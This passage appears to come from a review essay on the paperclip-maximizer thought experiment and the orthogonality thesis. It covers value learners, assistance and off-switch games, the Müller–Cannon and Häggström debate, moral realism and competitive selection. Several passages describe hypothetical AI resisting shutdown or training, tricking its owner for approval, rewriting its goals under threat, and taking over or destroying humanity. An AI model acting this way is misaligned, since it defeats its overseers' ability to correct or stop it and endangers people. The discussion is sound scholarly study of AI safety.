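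Soares offers humans as a counterexample. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Petersen could answer that natural selection, as Soares himself warns, is not a person with intentions. A closer comparison might be a young man whose parents raised him to take over the family farm. He would probably consider their hopes when deciding what to do with his life, especially if he had no firm plans. But he might still become a dentist, and nobody would say he had misunderstood his own goal. Petersen's conclusion depends on the designers' goals being decisive, but he says only that they are at least highly relevant to the machine's goals, and maybe the same.

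His argument is stronger when the uncertainty is about what a word means. If the machine's goal is to make what its designers called paperclips, it has to find out how they used the word, and it would learn that they never used it for something too small to see. But a machine that completed the definition correctly might still make far too many ordinary paperclips, because the definition doesn't specify when to stop.

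Even a machine that adopted its designer's purpose might be dangerous. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who takes revenge on her first boss, the owner of an office supply store, by having everyone and everything turned into paperclips. He replies that she too is part of many threads, so the machine would see no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It would have to find a coherent combination of everyone's goals, and he thinks doing so plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

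People's goals conflict, however, and coherence alone does not determine how to combine them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that serves several people whose wishes it does not know. They note that impossibility theorems from voting theory can apply, and that people may have an incentive to mislead the robot. In one of their games, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then acts to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs. Lying about their preferences means choosing a worse option for themselves, which discourages it to some extent. But the researchers chose to maximize the sum, and a machine that favoured the worst-off person, or its owner, could be just as consistent.

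Petersen recognises that consistency does not guarantee good values. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought that a perfectly coherent Caligula might try to maximize suffering. The argument therefore works only if the machine starts with other people's goals among the things it is trying to reconcile, and the backward step was supposed to supply those goals.

### A goal precise enough to escape the argument

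Petersen admits that his argument would not apply to a sufficiently simple goal. Engineers might describe a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, within stated tolerances, without specifying how to make one. If maximizing the number of these objects were enough to set off a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble." The machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and so no need to consider what its designers intended.

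He is inclined to doubt that such a goal is possible, perhaps because a machine clever enough to have so many means must have a more complicated goal than it seems to. Soares describes a better reason for doubt, though he was making a different point. Suppose programmers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's model of the world. Later the machine develops a better physics, in which protons, neutrons and electrons are basic and nothing is labeled "atom". The machine might then find no diamond anywhere. It has to work out that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers called carbon, and nobody knows a reliable way to make a machine do this. An exact description of a paperclip could run into the same trouble.

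So even a precise goal may need some interpretation, but the machine doesn't need the whole purpose to interpret it. Matching "alloy" to a new theory of matter takes knowledge of metallurgy and of how the programmers used the word, not an interest in offices. If the machine failed to make the match, it might stop pursuing paperclips altogether or pursue something nobody had thought of, and neither result would make it serve the purpose.

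Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. His summary lists five claims he attributes to Bostrom and one of his own about predecessors, and he notes that they are much less likely to all be true than any one is alone. As a rough guide, six independent claims with an 82% chance each would have about a 30% chance of all being true. The backward step looks less likely than 82%, so 30% seems generous. In 2020 Petersen called the earlier paper the best comfort he could offer in response to Bostrom, though "pretty cold" comfort.

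### Machines built to find out what people want

Designers could supply the missing step themselves. Bostrom's example is a machine whose final goal is to realise whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine doesn't know what those values are, so it studies the writer and guesses. It would have little incentive to harm people in the meantime, since the writer probably asked it not to. Petersen reports Bostrom's view that learning changes such a machine's beliefs about its goal without changing the goal. This avoids Hume's dilemma, because the contents of the envelope were the standard from the start.

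In *Learning What to Value* (2011), the AI researcher Daniel Dewey defined a general class of such machines, called value learners. A value learner can learn to maximize any utility function that is unknown to it at first, provided that its designers give it some idea of what counts as evidence about that function. Dewey, in *value loading*, describes how it chooses. Let *A* be the actions it could take, *e* the evidence so far, *W* the possible worlds and *U* the utility functions it considers. Writing *C(u)* for the claim that *u* is the correct one, it picks

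$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}P(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u\in U}u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w)$$

For each world that might result from an action, the machine averages the scores that different utility functions give that world, weighting each function by how likely it is to be correct. In Dewey's example, an AI completely trusts its programmers. When they say that giving cake is better than giving death, it treats a utility function that ranks cake above death as correct.

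A machine that only wants to hear approval would behave differently. *Superintelligence 21*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, imagines an owner who calls various actions "friendly". A machine rewarded by the word would want to hear it as often as possible, and might trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something hidden that it cares about. Tricking the owner would spoil the clue, just as someone who wants to help a friend gains nothing by making her lie about what she needs.

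The formula still leaves the designers with difficult decisions. Suppose the machine thinks there is only one chance in a million that tiny clips count as paperclips. A gram of steel would make one ordinary clip, or so many tiny ones that their expected number, even after allowing for that chance, is more than three million million. If the machine simply compares these numbers, it will make tiny clips. The designers would have to put the competing utility functions on a common scale, and asking what paperclips are for would not by itself tell the machine which scale to use.

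A learner may also have reason to interfere with its own training. Soares warns that a machine might remove the part of itself that learns if it foresaw that more training would make it rate outcomes it now likes lower. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when some kinds of agent would have a motive to influence the values they acquire, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent without one.

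The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley turned the idea into *assistance games*, in which a person and a robot share the same payoff but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the robot a fixed objective, to maximize the person's reward, and finds that the best strategies may involve the person actively teaching and the robot actively learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still uses this setup, and notes that what the robot learns from a person's action depends on how that person would have acted in other circumstances. For example, a robot learns more from its owner's silence if it knows he usually complains.

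In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show why such a robot might let people stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose a paperclip machine is considering melting down its owner's old vans. It estimates an 80% chance that he would welcome this, worth 10 to him, and a 20% chance that he would hate it, worth −30.

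| What the machine does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Melts the vans at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Asks, and the owner decides correctly | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Asking is best because the owner stops the plan exactly when it would be bad for him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot is never worse off letting a fully rational person decide, and strictly gains from it if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The benefit depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were certain that the owner would welcome the plan, asking would gain it nothing, and if it also thought he would mistakenly refuse one time in ten, asking would be worth 9 and acting at once would be worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler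 switch it off. Too much uncertainty is also a problem. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a very uncertain robot would defer so much that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

These machines find out what people want and change their plans accordingly, as the original objection expected any intelligent machine to do. But they do so because their designers made the person's payoff their final goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles. The first is that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The others are that it starts out uncertain about those preferences and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

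This design also assumes that people have definite preferences for the machine to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game takes for granted that a person has a utility function and represents uncertainty only about which one. If some human values cannot be measured against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought, there may be no true function to find. The owner of the paperclip factory may never have decided how many paperclips are worth a forest, in which case watching him more closely would not reveal an answer.

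## The case that a general intelligence would question its goal

Petersen's argument works only if the goal is vague enough to leave the machine something to work out. Another objection applies even to a machine that knows exactly what counts as a paperclip. People sometimes ask whether what they are doing is worth doing. A machine that surpassed them in every kind of thinking could presumably ask the same about making paperclips, and might then decide to do something better.

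### One word, two meanings

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use this thought to criticize the whole argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. They reconstruct that argument roughly as follows.

1. People may well build a superintelligent machine, and they would not be able to control it.
2. A machine of any level of intelligence can have any goal.
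3. So a superintelligent machine could bring about the end of humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which covers only prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. If the premises use the word in different senses, nothing follows from combining them, just as "rivers have banks" and "banks lend money" do not imply that rivers have something that lends money.

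A defender could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still affect its goals.

They think the argument would be valid if both premises were about general intelligence, but that the orthogonality thesis would then be hard to believe. A man whose parents raised him to count grains of sand could think about this aim and give it up, and a superintelligence should be able to do whatever a person can. They see four possible replies: that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would reflect but never change their goals, or that they would change their goals but not act on the new ones. All four seem to conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on a goal, revise it and act on the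 revised goal.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes hard to believe. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person and threatens nobody, because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous once it starts to think about its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer is already thinking about things outside the game, and that people can go further. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, but a general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that can think broadly enough to threaten humanity should, they argue, be able to go a little further and question its goal.

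These examples support less than the argument needs. The general gives up a battle for the sake of the war, and the adult gives up winning because she cares more about the child's enjoyment. Both drop a sub-goal after checking it against something that matters more to them. The paperclip machine can drop sub-goals in the same way, but it has no higher goal against which to check the goal of making paperclips.

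### Thoughts that a Go machine might have

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent successor to AlphaGo whose goal is to win at Go. In the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly cannot work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They use the example to argue that the usual story sets an arbitrary limit on what the machine can work out.

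The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in two ways. The machine may only be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, including whether it should keep promises. But the more intelligent a machine is, the harder it will find it to believe something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise that doesn't affect the number of wins is no better than breaking it, and an intelligent machine will not believe otherwise.

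Most people do not define "better" in terms of the machine's goal, and Häggström also considers definitions that do not refer to it. Killing everyone could be bad because it breaks the Ten Commandments, or because it leaves less pleasure and more suffering in the world. The Go machine could easily discover that its plan was bad in either sense. He thinks it would then say something like "Yes, but so what", because it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments.

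After Müller and Cannon posted their paper online, one reader in the discussion that followed, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, suggested a way to imagine a mind whose final goal is to win at Go. Suppose you are certain that someone has locked up the whole human race, including your children, and that everyone you now meet is an unconscious character in a simulation. You are playing white in a game of Go there. If white wins, everyone goes free, and if black wins, everyone is tortured forever. You would bribe your opponent without hesitation, and you would care about honourable play only as far as your reputation affected the game. You would understand every moral thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but hardly any would change what you did. The player in this story still has a human reason for wanting to win, so the story shows only how a single overriding aim can coexist with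 full understanding, not that a mind could have Go as its final goal.

The same discussion shows where the two sides misunderstand each other. According to one reply on behalf of the paper, its interpretation of the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent *cannot consider* whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. A reader answered that agents can consider anything without being moved by it. The philosopher Leonard Dung develops this answer in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and might write the best papers in ethics, but still have no motive to do what the papers recommended. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals can go with which levels of intelligence, and it places no limit on what a machine can think about. On this reading, the thesis could be true of general intelligence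 as well, and the two premises would be consistent. Whether it *is* true depends on what happens when a machine reflects.

### What would change its mind

Häggström considers Müller and Cannon's four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it had afterwards, because he defines an AI's goal as what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, since that may depend on its design. So the remaining dispute is whether reflection would lead it to change the goal.

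Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better", and its goal while it deliberates is still to make paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. A machine devoted to ecosystems would make fewer, so it keeps its current goal. Even though it reflects carefully, the machine shows goal-content integrity, the tendency to preserve its existing goal.

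The online essay *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* assumes that a paperclip maximizer cannot ask why it does what it does. The essay considers this a serious weakness, and predicts that an army of single-minded robots would lose to an army of robots that could doubt. But Häggström's machine can ask why it does what it does, and it answers that its actions lead to the most paperclips.

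The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not look beyond its narrow view, notice that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then pursue that. This answer is consistent, but it is true by definition, so it doesn't show which goal a real machine would have. Müller and Cannon could accept it and still claim that every general intelligence's goal includes that condition.

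The machine would switch goals if switching led to more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a still more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and demands that it adopt the same goal. If the machine refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If the machine agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Pretending to agree won't work, because the captor can read the machine's source code. The machine calculates that agreeing will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

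To accept the offer, the machine would have to be extremely sure that it could not escape. At a gram per paperclip, the heap would weigh about 100 billion tonnes, but the iron in the Earth would make more than $10^{27}$ paperclips. If the machine compared expected numbers of paperclips, it would refuse whenever it saw more than about one chance in ten billion of breaking free and using all that iron. Häggström adds that the machine might refuse in any case under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed account of rational choice, because nobody has a reason to threaten an agent that never gives in.

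*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) treats cases like this as counterexamples to the claim that any goal can go with any intelligence in *every* environment. These cases do not refute the claim that each combination is possible in some environment. They also give Müller and Cannon little support, because the machine gives up its paperclip goal only as a means to more paperclips and learns nothing about what is worth doing.

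### Do people change their final goals?

Müller and Cannon can still point to people, who seem to change their deepest aims without being offered a reward for it. Häggström suggests that people do this because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. They try out different goals until something feels right, and others can easily influence them. He thinks the nearest human equivalent of the paperclip machine is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

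Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by thinking about them. A reader in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* applied a similar idea to Müller and Cannon's example of a person brought up to make paperclips. As a child, that person may have made paperclips to please a parent or to stay safe. If so, giving up paperclip-making on leaving home changes only a sub-goal.

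This explanation fits many cases, but it can fit all of them only because nobody can inspect a person's final goals. Whenever someone seems to change one, a defender can say that a deeper goal was there all along. Müller and Cannon told this reader that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether an agent needs a fixed goal to judge anything. Without such a theory, the human evidence shows that minds like ours often revise what they care about, but not that every capable mind would.

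Another reader offered AIXI, the mathematical design for a reward-maximizing agent, as a superintelligence with a perfectly stable goal. The reply was that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so it cannot show how a system that can would behave. That is correct, so AIXI is not an example of general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. It would still be very dangerous if anyone could build it. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used AI that is purely instrumental could do great damage, perhaps enough to count as a catastrophe. They also allow that they may be wrong and that a sound argument for existential risk may exist.

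They do not appear to have published a formal answer to Häggström. In the online discussion, though, they said that people who describe machines as instrumentally intelligent should go beyond the standard theory of rational choice and explain in more detail what that means for the machines engineers are actually building. Häggström's reply does not give that explanation. It describes what a machine with paperclips as its final goal would do on reflection, and assumes that a machine can have such a goal.

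### If some things really are worth pursuing

Häggström's machine uses its goal as the only standard for judging that goal. Some philosophers think there is another standard, because some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants. This view is a form of *moral realism*, and it leads to a more ambitious version of the objection.

1. Some things are objectively worth pursuing, and an endless supply of paperclips is not one of them.
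2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind would find this out.
3. Any mind that found it out would act accordingly.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper is more cautious about how the AI would find these values, and gives only a "decent chance" that humans and AI would agree, since nobody knows exactly what the moral truths are or how to discover them.

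Häggström calls the combination of these claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it. He admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply to Lindenfors. The reply assumes that a sufficiently intelligent mind can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which is impossible if every such mind ends up pursuing what is objectively good. He concedes that this part of his argument is somewhat circular.

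Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, which in its strong form holds that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motive to do it. If these opinions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both, as the argument requires. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Hardly any of the specialists were thinking about machines, and majority support would not make either view true.

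Critics of the paperclip scenario can show that it is impossible only if all three premises hold, so defenders need just one to fail, and they need not deny that there are moral truths. In the discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one reader who was "very much a moral realist" thought that a machine could know perfectly well that making paperclips was wrong and still make them. Müller and Cannon had suggested that defenders might save their argument by holding that all goals are equally good, in which case human extinction is bad only according to somebody's ethics. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". Although he is very sceptical of moral realism, he says that he argues about the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

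Bostrom does not dispute the first premise, but he questions whether the other two follow from intelligence, since a skilled planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. He does not say what that faculty might be. One candidate might be the ability to feel pain. A machine that had never felt pain might predict everything people say about it and still not understand why it matters.

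A realist can reply that mathematics also deals with truths nobody can see or touch. A machine able to conquer the world would know a great deal of mathematics, so it seems odd that it should fail only at questions of value. But the machine needs correct mathematics for its engineering, and it can do that engineering without a worthwhile goal. The forum essay *The Superwisdom Thesis* avoids this difficulty by defining intelligence to include the ability to tell valuable things from worthless ones, but a new definition would not make the paperclip machine any less dangerous.

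The premise about motive has a similar problem. Dung argues that it is a misreading of internalism to infer that a machine that judged killing to be wrong would be reluctant to kill. Internalists already have to explain *amoralists*, people who can discuss right and wrong expertly and do not care about either. A strong internalist accepts that such people exist but denies that they are making genuine moral judgements, because a genuine judgement would motivate them at least a little. She would say the same of a machine that announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

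Müller and Cannon doubt that a superintelligence could have moral insight but no moral motivation, and ask whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous. The paperclip machine does have motivation, but only to make paperclips. To show that such a machine is impossible, a critic must argue that nothing could learn as much about right and wrong as it knows without coming to care. That is a claim about how minds work, whereas Dung reads internalism as only a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements.

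### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit imagined a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and argued that a preference like this can be irrational even if the man has no false beliefs. If Parfit was right, a fully informed preference for paperclips over people might also be irrational, and a superintelligence might notice this.

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man by asking what he would be like. Her example, Hortense, plots to have thugs drag her to the hospital. Hortense seems to Petersen to change her final goals twice a week, almost as if two agents were at war in one body. Street points out that Hortense could avoid the trouble by paying for the anaesthetic, as the rest of us would.

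Street also describes a calmer character, whom the philosopher Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, calls Indy. Because of a strange evolutionary history, Indy's psychology changes every Tuesday, when he still feels pain but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk on hot coals. If he woke in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. He does not seem irrational, and he has no inner conflict. Petersen agrees that Indy is coherent, but thinks this is because Indy always wants to avoid the distress that pain normally causes.

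Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he does not suffer on Tuesdays. He proposes a cleaner test, in which Indy must choose between two experiences produced by a machine. One is intense suffering on Tuesday, after the machine has convinced him that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. The other is moderate suffering on Wednesday. Someone truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays would choose the intense suffering, so if Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference is as irrational as it ever seemed.

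The paperclip machine resembles Chappell's version of the man far more than it resembles Hortense. It wants paperclips every day, so it never has to hire thugs against its future self, and Petersen's charge of incoherence does not apply to it. Anyone who calls it irrational must appeal to a standard beyond consistency, as Chappell's readers do if they share his intuition about the man. The man's case lends some support to the premise that there are better and worse things to want. But he could still be very good at making appointments, so his case does not support the premise that becoming more intelligent would cure him.

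### What a moral machine might do with us

Even if all three premises are true, and every superintelligence discovers what is good and pursues it, people would be safe only if what is good includes their survival. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a machine that finds that pleasure is the only thing of value. It would try to turn all available matter, including human brains, which produce pleasure very inefficiently, into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Bostrom considered a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium and humans keep the Milky Way, but a machine that only did what was best would have no reason to accept it. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that humanity's extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse the idea.

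*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) expects that a superintelligence would revise and improve existing moral theories, and that its ethics would inevitably diverge from ours in time. The paper suggests that if a machine's ethics became incomprehensible to us, that would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived. People would then have trouble telling whether the machine had discovered something or gone wrong.

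Reflection might also limit the goals a machine could keep without leading every mind to the same one. Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that a reflecting machine's goal might drift until it settled at one of several stable points. A reader of Müller and Cannon's paper imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent. Each might drop many confused opinions and still prefer their own country, because the preference came from their history and not from an argument. If machines are like this, reflection would rule out some goals but not determine which of the rest a machine ended up with, so its designers would have to give it the right starting goal. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which in his view lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe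 from AI in the next hundred years at about 10%.

Even if the realist argument succeeded, it would not quite support the original objection, which was that the machine would understand that people make paperclips to sell and use them. Understanding that is much easier than discovering a moral truth, and it leaves open whether the customers' wishes are worth satisfying. A machine that knew what was objectively worth doing might close a factory whose customers were happy, or ignore the owner's purpose because it had found a better one.

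## Whether intelligence and goals develop together

A machine that starts out wanting paperclips may stop wanting them as it becomes more intelligent. Many critics accept the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist, but doubt that any real process would produce one. They reject the strong form, which holds that wanting paperclips makes a mind no harder to build. The online essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people worried about AI often defend only the possibility of an unfriendly machine, then write as if they had shown it to be likely. Other critics go further and argue that whatever makes a machine intelligent also shapes what it wants.

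### Knowledge that evolved to serve needs

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that evolution gave animals knowledge and values together because both helped them survive. Animals that ate poisonous berries were less likely to leave descendants, so animals evolved a dislike of bitter tastes. The evolutionary theorist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms *vicarious selectors*, because they stand in for natural selection by preventing harmful actions before they kill the animal. The dislike is both a value and a prediction that the berry will make the animal ill. Eyesight likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the rest. Newer selectors, including human reasoning and social norms, work alongside the old ones, and the brain does not combine them all into a single score.

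Heylighen thinks any real intelligence needs filters like these because of the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world presents far more possibilities. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents. It would also have to consider how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal stops the termites but the metal can rust. Heylighen concludes that a machine guided only by its paperclip count would never finish planning.

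Chess is an awkward example for his argument. AlphaZero cannot examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet it plays better than any person because it learned which positions are promising and concentrates on those. Everything it learned serves the single goal of winning. An agent does need a sense of what is relevant, but what is relevant can depend on almost any goal. A wolf and a sheep notice different things in the same field, and a paperclip machine would notice the iron ore. It would not need a complete list of obstacles, since people build factories without one.

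The frame problem poses more difficulty for the claim that every goal is equally easy to build into a machine. AlphaZero could learn which moves mattered by playing millions of games against itself, but a machine cannot learn to take over a planet through that kind of practice. It would have to learn much of what is relevant from another source, and the obvious one today is human writing, which is full of human values.

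Heylighen thinks language models pick up human values along with human knowledge, because the texts they learn from contain both. If asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, he says, a model might consider new molecular techniques, including some that could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips. He puts the probability that it would suggest using people at zero, because hardly anything in its training texts would make that a plausible next step. He does not claim that machines have evolved values of their own. A computer program does not maintain its own body, and it stops if the power fails. People select AI systems for usefulness, so he sees no reason for them to want survival or dominance.

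Heylighen's figure of zero is too low, because people have written many crime novels and histories of massacres, and he himself makes an exception for commentary on Bostrom's story. A model that learns from these texts what people find acceptable also learns what they find monstrous, and developers then train it further. Still, he gives a good reason to think that such a model does not start as a bare planner into which someone inserts a goal. The goal of making endless paperclips would have to displace habits of judgement that the model already had.

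In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) takes a position between Heylighen's and Bostrom's. She argues that a mind's values are not neatly separate from the beliefs that improve with intelligence. Some values depend on concepts that change as the mind learns, as when a machine built to make diamonds develops a physics without atoms. But she rejects what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her main reason is that formal theories of ideal rationality do not specify the utility function, so two perfectly rational agents could want different things.

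### What competition would favour

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 online essay, defends a view close to the one Taylor rejects. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who held that useful means such as survival, resources and greater ability tend to become ends in themselves. The essay accepts that strange minds are possible, and that a machine can know what people meant without caring. But it disputes that a machine that keeps improving itself would stay devoted to some trivial goal it picked up in training. It argues that when such machines compete, those that value intelligence and keep their options open will beat those that don't.

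A paperclip maximizer would have two burdens in this competition that its rivals lack. It must hold on to the idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and keep translating between that idea and whatever it now thinks the world consists of. It must also refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. The author points out that human drives became more complex as people became cleverer. An urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the cosmic microwave background, and a wish for status helped to produce rockets and category theory.

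Defenders can reply that a paperclip machine would pursue intelligence and resources for now and make its paperclips later. The author grants this but thinks it leaves open which machines would survive repeated redesign and competition. The answer depends partly on how large the paperclip machine's extra burdens are. Suppose it grows by 9.9% a year while a rival grows by 10%. After 500 years the rival would be about 1.6 times as large, but by then each would have grown more than 300 billion billion times over and would probably have run out of planets to use. A disadvantage that small would matter only if the machines fought and the stronger one took everything.

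The strongest objection, in the author's view, is that a machine might defeat all its rivals early and then face no competition to remove its odd goal. The author answers that such a machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its copies and watch for new threats. But it could use intelligence for these jobs as it uses steel, without valuing it for its own sake. Bostrom's story is about a machine in this position, and the author concedes that the argument is much less comforting if a trivial goal becomes fixed before competition can act on it.

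It is also uncertain whether competition favours intelligence. One reader mentioned ants, which are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so well. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and pick up useful techniques from one another, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

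The author names findings that would count against the argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping exactly the goals they were trained on while their picture of the world changes. But even if the argument is right, it offers people little protection. The author does not claim that a superintelligence would be safe or share human morality, and expects that a real one might not care whether we survive. A machine that valued only greater intelligence could take the Earth apart to build computers instead of paperclips.

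### A machine that rewrites its own goal

Competition could also lead a machine to change its goal deliberately. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine a machine that is less intelligent than a person and wants only paperclips. When it reaches human level, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity and gives each of the three goals a third of the weight. Because the programmers may suspect it of pretending, it makes its code easier to read and lets them check. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it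 is able to.

A machine would normally change its goal in this way only if it cared how others treated it, if they could at least partly observe its goal, and if it expected the change to serve its old goal. The new goal need not be kinder. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips and lets the enemies see this. They then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its old goal of having more paperclips.

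A series of such changes can go badly wrong by the standard of the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer become allies and agree to value both products equally. A powerful third machine then threatens war unless they learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They calculate that the three machines together could make enough thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now hates the only thing it originally wanted, although each change seemed like an improvement at the time.

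How much a machine would change its goal depends on its environment. If it is by far the most powerful agent around, it has no reason to change its goal. If it faces a few agents strong enough to harm or help it, it will probably make some changes. In the paper's most extreme case, many machines with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, and nobody can coordinate a truce. Each machine then gains by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more trustworthy ally or a more frightening enemy. Eventually, nearly everything the survivors want concerns influencing one another, and they may all have almost the same utility function.

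Miller and his co-authors call this a counterexample to the "strong" orthogonality thesis, which they define as the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. It does not refute their "weak" thesis, which requires only *some* suitable environment. It does not refute Yudkowsky's strong form either, because their machine has no difficulty having paperclips as its goal or planning how to make them. It gives up the goal because others reward it for doing so.

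Under both arguments from competition, machines' goals would converge, but on different things. In the selection essay, the survivors would value intelligence, while Miller and his co-authors expect machines to value whatever makes other machines treat them well. In both cases, people matter only if they are strong enough to bargain with. The story of the cautious programmers does suggest useful safeguards, though. It turns out well because the programmers could read the machine's goal and could have switched it off.

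### Are cleverer systems more single-minded?

The machines in these stories start with one definite goal. Heylighen thinks a highly capable system would have many goals, as people do, and that having many goals helps make people adaptable. People's goals can conflict, as when they eat without restraint while hungry and remember their diets afterwards. If minds generally become less single-minded as they become more intelligent, a superintelligence is unlikely to be a paperclip maximizer.

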